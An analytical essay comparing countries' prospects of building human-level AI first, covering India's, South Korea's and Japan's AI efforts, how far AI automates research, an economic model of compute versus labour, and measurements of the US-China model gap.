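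The chart covers only selected countries, so a country missing from it may still have produced models. Its bars add up to 89 models, while Epoch's total for the year was 95, so a few could have come from other countries. The count can also miss models. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that Stanford agreed to raise South Korea's count to eight after the South Korean government asked for another check. An Indian or Japanese model could have been missed in the same way.

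Epoch AI's separate list of large models is a useful check because it depends on size rather than importance. It covers models that took more than 10^23 calculations to train, which can cost as little as a few hundred thousand dollars. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) shows that Japan, South Korea, Bulgaria and Finland were on the list in August 2026, but India was not. India probably should have been, since its largest new model has 105 billion parameters and would have passed the threshold after a fairly short training run. The list is therefore only weak evidence for India's low ranking, but it shows that Japan has been building large models that Epoch did not class as notable.

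Counts of leading researchers match the models better. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces a chart from The Economist that ranks countries by where NeurIPS first authors worked. In 2025, South Korea was third, and neither Japan nor India was in the top ten, though Japan had been in 2016. The tenth country had only about 86 first authors, so India had fewer, despite its 50,460 authors and inventors.

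South Korea's advantage seems to lie in how it uses its researchers. Five of its eight notable models came from a government competition to build Korean AI, and four of the eight came from one company, LG. South Korea spends about 5% of its national income on research and development, while India spends about 0.6%. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of its newest chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies. None of this has made South Korea a contender to build human-level AI first, because a notable model can be far behind the frontier, but it has taken South Korea further than programmers alone have taken India.

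### The best case for India

Optimists about India can argue that it may be at an earlier point on the path China took. China's best AI researchers used to leave too, but then more of them stayed and some of the others came home. MacroPolo found that almost none of the top-tier researchers with undergraduate degrees from India worked there in 2019, but about a fifth did by 2022. American policy could speed up the change, since Indians receive about 70% of H-1B visas and the $100,000 visa fee falls mostly on them.

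Unlike China, India can buy the best American chips. The November 2026 export rule does not name it. Google said in 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on an AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI projects in India. Indian developers can also start from open-weight models and published methods instead of repeating ten years of research.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, argues that India should invest in its own models, compute and talent to depend less on foreign platforms, according to Business Today's *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (2026). Sarvam would benefit from such spending. His argument is also about independence, which India could achieve with models well behind the frontier.

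This case is plausible if human-level AI is 15 years away. If it is five years away, India would have to do in that time what took China much longer, and with far less money. The American data centres in India would not make it the first country to build human-level AI either, since a model that Google trained in Visakhapatnam would be American.

### India's chips, money and models

In 2024 India's cabinet approved a budget of ₹10,372 crore, then about $1.2 billion, for the IndiaAI Mission. The Colossus 2 data center in Memphis cost about 30 times as much. In mid-2026 Moonshot AI raised nearly three times the mission's budget in a single funding round.

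The mission subsidises AI chips that private companies own and rent out. Officials put the pool at about 38,000 chips at the start of 2026. Even if every chip matched an H100, the pool would have less than half the computing power of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a report by the news agency ANI, says the mission had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August. The 100,000 chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra would use that many chip-hours in under four days. The total seems to leave out the largest grants. In 2025 the government promised Sarvam 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. That grant alone comes to about 18 million chip-hours, which OpenAI's chips would use in about a week.

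India also seems to lack enough developers ready to use its chips. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies won bids to supply chips under the mission and will probably offer capacity to foreign customers. They may do this just because it earns them more, but a country with many developers trying to build frontier models would have few chips to spare.

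The IndiaAI Mission is backing 20 proposals for Indian models. Madgula's *The Indian Indigenous AI Model Map* (2026) says that three models made headlines at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February. The best known come from Sarvam, which has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 27 times as many parameters as the larger of these. In July the minister responsible for the mission also named a speech model from Gnani.AI and the multilingual models of BharatGen, a publicly funded project, according to *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

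Sarvam trains its models from scratch in India, but its strategy is to sell AI that suits Indian customers and help them install it, according to *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). The company is not really trying to catch the leaders. It raised $300 million in 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 billion. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government is to receive 1% to 2% of the company in return for cheap compute.

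In November 2026 Sarvam said it would also run other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones, for its customers. Some Indians asked why a company with public support was building a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, think the question is legitimate but blame government policy more than Sarvam. In their view, India has picked a few champions without building the industry those companies need around them. The comparison with China supports their view, since Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai compete and learn from one another's papers.

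Supporters of the mission often cite India's third place in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy ranking. The ranking combines many indicators, several of which rise with a large population of developers and students. It is a reasonable measure of a country's AI activity but a poor measure of how close the country is to the frontier.

### Where India's engineers work

India loses many of its best people before they start their careers. Prithwiraj Choudhury, Ina Ganguli and Patrick Gaulé studied the 1,000 top scorers in the 2010 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges. They found that 36% had moved abroad within eight years, including 62% of the top 100. Two of the eight Google researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017, the design behind today's language models, took their first degrees in India.

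Stanford HAI finds that in 2025 India had the largest net outflow of AI authors and inventors of any country it covers, about 200 people a year if its figures are monthly. The number is small, but the exam study suggests that a large share of those who leave could be among the people most able to lead a frontier project.

Programmers who stay in India mostly build software for foreign clients. The industry association Nasscom estimated that India's technology sector employed 5.8 million people in the year to March 2025 and earned about $283 billion, roughly four-fifths of it from exports. Much of the work is maintaining and adapting other companies' systems. The client decides what to build, usually owns the result, and pays largely according to how many people the Indian company assigns. The Indian company therefore has little reason to spend billions of dollars on a model that might fail.

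This work produces many engineers who can keep large systems running, which is useful to an AI developer, but few who have chosen a research direction and raised the money to pursue it. Many of India's strongest engineers also work in the Indian offices of foreign companies, where the parent company owns whatever they invent.

Some industry leaders think India is right not to compete. In 2024 Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the outsourcing company Infosys, said that India should leave large language models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on using AI. Others are less sure, and HCLTech, another big outsourcing company, led Sarvam's funding round. If such companies invested heavily in models, the optimists' case would be much stronger.

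### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan made its own attempt with far more money. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year programme to build what it called fifth-generation computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then microprocessors, and the fifth was meant to reason. A new research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, led the work under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with engineers on loan from Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other large manufacturers.

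Fuchi's team based the design on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Taro is Hanako's father and that a father is a parent, the computer can infer that Taro is Hanako's parent. ICOT planned machines in which many processors would draw such inferences at the same time. The target was 100 million to a billion inferences a second, thousands of times faster than the computers of the day. The planners hoped such machines would eventually translate between languages, understand speech and give expert advice.

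The announcement alarmed other governments, because Japanese companies were already beating American ones in cars and memory chips. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American companies formed a joint research consortium in Texas, and the Pentagon began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which it expected to cost about $1 billion over a decade. Britain responded with the £350 million Alvey programme.

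ICOT built working parallel machines, and some of them drew inferences about as fast as the lower end of its target. But hardly anyone wanted them, because ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that standard workstations could do similar work for much less money, and they ran the software customers already had. The deeper problem with logic programming was that people had to write the rules. Translation and common sense turned out to need far more rules than experts could supply, with exceptions to nearly all of them. When the project ended in 1992, after spending more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million), the ministry gave the project's software away.

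A lack of programmers did not cause this failure. Japan picked a technical approach early, organised its best companies around it, and stayed with it while the rest of the field moved on. The approach that eventually worked also had roots in Japan. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the broadcaster NHK's laboratories, published the neocognitron, an image-recognition network that anticipated modern deep learning. It needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had.

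The episode also suggests that rivals' worry is a poor guide to who will win a race. In 1983 well-informed Americans thought Japan might win, but it didn't. A government that commits to one design for human-level AI today would take the same risk as Japan did, while a country with several competing developers can still succeed if some of them are wrong.

### Japan now

Japan has several AI developers, but none is near the frontier. Preferred Networks builds the PLaMo models and designs its own AI chips, while the telecoms company NTT makes small models that are cheap to run. Sakana AI, which two former Google researchers co-founded in Tokyo, is best known for the AI Scientist, a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results. The system is an early attempt to automate AI research, but the original version relied on other companies' models.

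The Japanese government has quickly increased its funding for chips and AI. In 2024 it promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by 2030, mostly for chips, including support for Rapidus, a new company that aims to mass-produce advanced processors in Hokkaido from 2027. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported a government plan to give about ¥1 trillion over five years to a new venture, involving SoftBank and Preferred Networks, that would build a model with a trillion parameters. SoftBank has more money for AI than any other Japanese company, but it is mainly financing an American contender, OpenAI, in which it has invested more than $30 billion of its own money.

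Japan's main strength is hardware. Japanese companies make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that chip factories use to print circuits. The food company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film used in the packages of advanced processors. Lasertec dominates the market for machines that inspect the masks used to make the most advanced chips. Japan could use these positions to slow down other countries' AI development, but they would not help it much in building its own AI.

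Japan lacks programmers. In 2019 its economy ministry estimated that the country could be short of up to 790,000 IT workers by 2030 if demand grew rapidly. The ministry's lowest estimate was about 160,000. Japanese companies also tend to outsource their software work. About 70% of Japan's IT staff work for technology suppliers, compared with about 35% in the United States, which puts many of them in much the same position as India's outsourcing engineers.

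The shortage probably makes it harder for Japanese companies to use AI. It is a less convincing explanation for why Japan has no frontier model, because South Korea has slightly fewer AI authors and inventors and makes fewer GitHub commits. Japan has lacked a company that spends on models the way OpenAI or Moonshot does. The ¥1 trillion venture reported in newspapers would be a modest start, at roughly $1.3 billion a year if spread over five years.

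### Who gains from a technology

Large numbers of programmers may matter more for using AI than for inventing it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, change an economy only as they spread through many industries. The countries that gain most are therefore those with enough ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to factories, offices and farms. Many other accounts of economic power give most of the credit to the country that invents a technology and dominates the new industry.

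In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry and much of the most advanced science, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to America's many mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and interchangeable parts from one industry to the next. In his last historical case, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and many people expected its economy to overtake America's. But American companies used computers more widely, partly because American universities trained many more people in software.

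On this view, India's 27 million developers are an asset, even though they have not produced a frontier model. But how widely skill is spread also matters, and the results from Loyalka and his colleagues are bad news for both India and China. A country can lead the world in research with a few excellent universities, but it needs competent graduates from ordinary ones to put AI into every hospital and warehouse. Students at ordinary American universities did as well in that exam as students at elite Indian and Chinese ones.

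Ding's argument is about who benefits over several decades, so it does not predict who will build human-level AI first. The history may also be a poor guide here. The supply of engineers mattered so much for electric motors because engineers had to rewire factories to use them. Human-level AI could do much of the engineering needed to put it to use, in which case a country such as Japan could rent AI to do the work of software engineers it never trained.

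## Whether AI that writes code makes human programmers matter less

A company that needs more programming done can now run more copies of an AI model instead of hiring people. The copies run on chips, so a country with plenty of compute can use some of it to make up for a shortage of programmers. A country short of chips can't make up for that shortage with spare programmers. If the copies are good enough, India's millions of developers will count for even less in the race to build human-level AI, and Japan's shortage of developers will be less of a handicap.

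Whether AI models are good enough to make human programmers matter less depends on the kind of work. Models write code about as well as skilled people when a computer can check the result, and they design experiments well when someone else has set the problem. They are still poor at deciding which problems are worth working on.

### Writing code

METR usually measures a model's ability to work alone by its time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

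The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and they found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

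METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical experts.

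OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. METR's time horizons would suggest a much higher success rate on such short tasks. Work inside a company is probably harder because it depends on a large body of existing code and on things colleagues know but have never written down. Staff may also be giving the agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

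The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. Inference code has to use each chip as efficiently as possible, and few people can write it well either. A country that lacks experienced systems programmers therefore can't yet rely on AI to do their work. It can more safely rely on AI for routine work, but that is also the easiest work to hire people for.

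Automated programming is also expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, several times the salary of a typical American programmer. OpenAI's actual costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but chips being used to write code can't run experiments at the same time.

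### Running experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can decide which experiments to run, separately from whether they can program them. It includes eight research problems, such as choosing training data or refining a trained model. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI coder, the same one in every attempt, wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave them the same coder and limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt set the human standard.

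Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the human standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours on the chip to reach some score, a model 2.3 times as efficient would need about 17. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and about every three months since then.

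The quality of the models' final solutions improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So the models have recently improved mostly in how quickly they reach a given result. They were also worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied from run to run, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

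Every problem came with a fast, reliable score, which researchers at the frontier often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also seen their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

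Evidence from inside companies is harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown, as the newsletter The Rundown AI points out. More than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

### Choosing what to try

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that introduced a component new to the literature. They found none in the human experts' submissions either. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for either people or models to invent much.

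Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 individual experiments from the best tenth of attempts, including failed ones, and again found no new components. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. That has been enough for rapid progress so far, but progress may slow if further gains need new ideas.

Because the researchers set the problems, *TasteVal* does not test whether models can choose good ones. METR came closer when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

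Models also struggle to recognise good proposals by others. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher.

Judgement may lag behind coding because reinforcement learning depends on quick checking, and it may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Judgement could still improve quickly if developers find a good way to train it, and *TasteVal* shows that one part of it has already improved quickly.

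### A formula for compute and labour

Economists use a simple formula to show how much research a country gets from compute (K) and labour (L). If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it is:

research output = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace the other. When it is zero, extra compute doesn't help a country that is short of researchers, just as a delivery company with one driver delivers no more with seven vans than with one. When it is very high, compute and researchers are almost interchangeable, and only the total matters. At 0.5, extra compute still helps a country that is short of researchers, but not much.

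Suppose country A has seven units of compute and one of labour, while country B has one of compute and two of labour. The compute ratio is close to the American lead over China, but the labour figures are invented. A's research output is 1/(0.5/7 + 0.5/1), or 1.75, and B's is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. A has seven times as much compute but does only 1.3 times as much research, because it has too few people to use its chips well.

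Now suppose a new model can turn one unit of compute into one unit of automated labour. A converts three units, which leaves it with four units each of compute and labour, and its output rises to 4.0. B is already short of compute, so converting any would lower its output, and converting half a unit would reduce it to 0.83. B therefore converts nothing and stays at 1.33, so A now does 3.0 times as much research as B.

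With other elasticities, the result before automation changes a great deal and the result afterwards changes less:

| Elasticity of substitution | A's output relative to B's, before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2.58 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Automating programming helps country A most when compute is a poor substitute for programmers (a low elasticity of substitution), because in that case most of A's compute was being wasted for lack of programmers. If compute could replace programmers perfectly, A would never have needed more of them, and automating their work would change nothing.

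The result also depends on how much labour a unit of compute can produce. If one unit of compute produced ten units of labour, A's output would rise to about 8.2 and B's to only 1.4, so A would do almost six times as much research. As the labour produced per unit of compute rose further, the ratio of A's output to B's would approach seven, the same as the ratio of their compute, whatever the elasticity. The number of human programmers in each country would then hardly matter.

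Seven times the research effort would not necessarily produce seven times the progress, because people and models working at the same time often duplicate work. If progress grew only with the square root of effort, a sevenfold increase in effort would make progress about 2.6 times as fast.

The example also treats each country as a single developer. At the end of 2025, the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total between them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch's estimate for all of China, including smuggled chips. American developers therefore have a large advantage in compute even without pooling it.

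### Estimates of the elasticity

Published estimates of the elasticity for AI research vary widely. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If compute substitutes well for people, a company should respond by using much more compute per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that a 1% fall in the relative price of compute went with about 2.6% more compute per employee.

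They then tried a model in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as frontier models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than salaries because frontier models grew quickly. This time the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Its margin of error includes 0.5.

Neither estimate is strong. The data covers only 27 company-years. Whitfill and Wu lacked better figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of each company's training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. For the model with an elasticity near zero, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, so they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

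Anthropic provides a more recent, indirect test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the capabilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as before, and that automation probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's plausible range for the speed-up is about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

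In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what this would mean for Anthropic's researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, so the company must be finding them two to three times as fast. If the elasticity is one and the weights are equal, research output rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply the researchers' labour by four to nine. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

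Anthropic's staff informally report that AI speeds them up about twelvefold. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20% faster.

An elasticity of 0.5 is hard to reconcile with Cotra's figures. A company that started with one unit each of compute and labour could at most double its output by adding labour alone. If Anthropic is finding better methods two to three times as fast, either compute and labour replace each other more easily than that, or AI has also made the company's experiments more productive. The *TasteVal* results make the second explanation plausible. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, an elasticity of 0.5 is still possible.

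### Why a few researchers may matter more

Automating the rest of the work could make good judgement more valuable. Suppose that research needs a third input, judgement (J), which AI cannot supply, and that all three inputs have equal weight:

research output = 3 / (1/K + 1/L + 1/J)

If A has one unit of judgement and B has two, A's output after automation is 2.0 and B's is 1.5. A's lead shrinks from 3.0 times to 1.3 times, because its automated programmers now have too few people to direct them. Doubling A's judgement would raise its output by 30% before automation and by 50% afterwards.

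Speed has a similar limit. If choosing what to try takes a tenth of a researcher's working time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the researcher can work at most ten times as fast. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up would therefore mean that AI had taken over, or greatly accelerated, at least nine-tenths of the work.

The remaining human work also affects whether AI progress can sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current gain at 9% per point and think it is rising. Jaffe and Sherburn add the effect of better experiments and find that progress could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI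 did all the research. If a third of research spending still went to people, this would hold only under the more optimistic assumptions.

Given these results, the case for China depends on its best researchers rather than its total number of programmers. This weakens the case, because MacroPolo found that the United States was still the leading place to work for roughly the top 2% of researchers in 2022. But it also means that a country could lose a great deal if only a few dozen people left. AI judgement is still poor, but if models learn to choose research problems as well as the best people do, human talent of every kind will matter much less.

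### Who can use the automated researchers

American companies sell access to their models abroad, and Chinese developers let anyone download theirs, so other countries can also use automated programmers. In the two-input example, B could rent automated labour that runs on A's chips. However much it rented, its output would rise from 1.33 to no more than 2.0, because it would still lack compute for experiments. A country with two units of compute and half a unit of labour would gain more, because renting another one and a half units of labour could raise its output from 0.8 to 2.0. Renting automated programmers therefore helps a country like Japan more than one like India.

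Better choice of experiments is different, because it works like extra compute. If both countries get a model that doubles what they learn from each unit of experimental compute, B's output rises by half, to 2.0, and A's rises from 4.0 to about 5.5. A's lead then falls from 3.0 times to 2.7 times. An open-weight model that was good at designing experiments could therefore help Chinese developers make up for some of their shortage of chips.

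But the countries might not have equally good models, because a developer has good reason to hold back a model that speeds up its own research. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It would presumably be at least as careful with a model that was unusually good at research.

Even a short delay would matter. At the doubling times that METR and *TasteVal* report, if a developer's models were four months behind a rival's, its automated researchers would have less than half the time horizon of the rival's and would learn about 40% as much from each hour of computing.

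## How likely a follower is to overtake the leader

AI companies often overtake one another. On Epoch AI's capability index, the lead passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times from September 2024 to June 2026. But Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and that the best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

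If human-level AI is about three years away, a simple calculation from these figures gives China roughly a one in five chance of being ahead when it arrives. That estimate is probably a little high, because American models pulled further ahead in late 2026. But it depends on the assumed gap between the two countries, and by some measures they are almost level.

### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch's index treats AI models rather like students who have sat different exams. Few models take every test and some tests are much harder than others, so a plain average of scores would mislead. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest version:

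chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding. Once all models are scored on the same scale, the gap is the time since an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, scored 157.3 when it came out on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had scored slightly less in February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 158.6 on 5 March. By that measure, K3 was a little over four months behind. But the margin of error is large, and the gap would be seven months at the bottom of Epoch's range for K3 and under three months at the top.

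CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a similar method and found a longer gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. Epoch's scores show nearly the same gap for V4 Pro, but a gap of only five months for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which came out four days before V4 Pro and scored higher. So CAISI's figure is probably right for DeepSeek but too long for China as a whole.

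In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, released in June, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. This implies a gap of six months, while Epoch's scores imply seven. The two organisations use some of the same tests, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two fully independent estimates would be.

### Why some comparisons show near-parity

The best American model scored 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI figures reported in Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had about 40 fewer. The scores are based on votes by users who compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one.

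The percentage means very little, because the zero on this scale is arbitrary. If the organisers gave every model an extra 1,000 points, the predicted votes would stay the same but the gap would fall to 1.6%. The 40-point difference is more informative, because on the usual scale for such rankings it means users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

That is close, but it reflects the questions that users ask. If both models can write a decent cover letter, voters will choose between them on style. Votes are a poor way to find out which model could run a research project, because few voters could judge the result.

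Other percentage gaps also tend to look small when the tests are easy for both sides, and they don't show how long the follower would take to catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a new record low of about 3%. Later that month the best Chinese model scored about a fifth lower than the best American one on an index with harder tests.

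### Tuning for the test

DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI found a gap of about eight months, and the difference came mainly from tests DeepSeek hadn't reported. On a public mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

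GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

Developers can get flattering results by training a model on material that resembles a public test, or by choosing which results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines the 35 tests that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but 24 of the 35 measured vision or work as an agent, and none was a serious test of mathematics. When Epoch tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

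American developers choose flattering tests too. CAISI's results also call for some caution, because it is part of a government that wants American companies to win, but it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has less of a stake in the contest, and it also found a gap of several months. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI estimated the two leading open-weight models, both Chinese, to be four to seven months behind in hacking ability. Through most of 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so China was catching up.

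Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28 or 29. In another test, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 never did. But K3 was ahead of every American model at designing web pages, so whether it had caught up depended heavily on the task.

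### From Kimi K3 to December 2026

The day after Moonshot announced K3, the news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The best support for the headline came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). K3 scored within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the leader, and cost about a third as much per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

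scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score. Artificial Analysis chooses how much each test counts, and in July it gave more than half of the weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, which suited K3. Epoch's method gives more credit for success on hard tests.

K3 ranked third in the world in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI business had all released newer models. American models held all top ten places by 8 December, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, the same score as Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1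 Pro. Models from Alibaba, Z.ai and StepFun took places 15 to 17.

| Date in 2026 | Version of the index | Gap between the best American and Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| January | Older | 4 points |
| July | Older | 3 points |
| Late October | Version 5 | 12 points |
| 8 December | Version 5 | 18 points |

Part of the jump between July and October comes from a change to the index. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5, which raised the share of the score based on unpublished questions or answers from 45% to 60% and gave four complex agent tasks a combined weight of 55%. Chinese models did badly on some of these tasks. In a test of independent scientific research, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

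But the new tests can't be the whole explanation. K3 had already dropped to ninth before the change, and the gap then grew from 12 points to 18 within version 5. In about six weeks the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. Six weeks is a short time, and several American companies happened to release new models in November, so the next few Chinese releases could reverse some of that growth.

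The 18 points also can't be converted into months without version 5 scores for older American models. Other estimates suggest that the gap is back to about its average since 2023, or slightly above it. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months in late November and attributed it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

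The imbalance in computing power is some reason to expect a larger gap. Huxiu cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have as much compute as 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips. That would be five times as much as ByteDance's main AI research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

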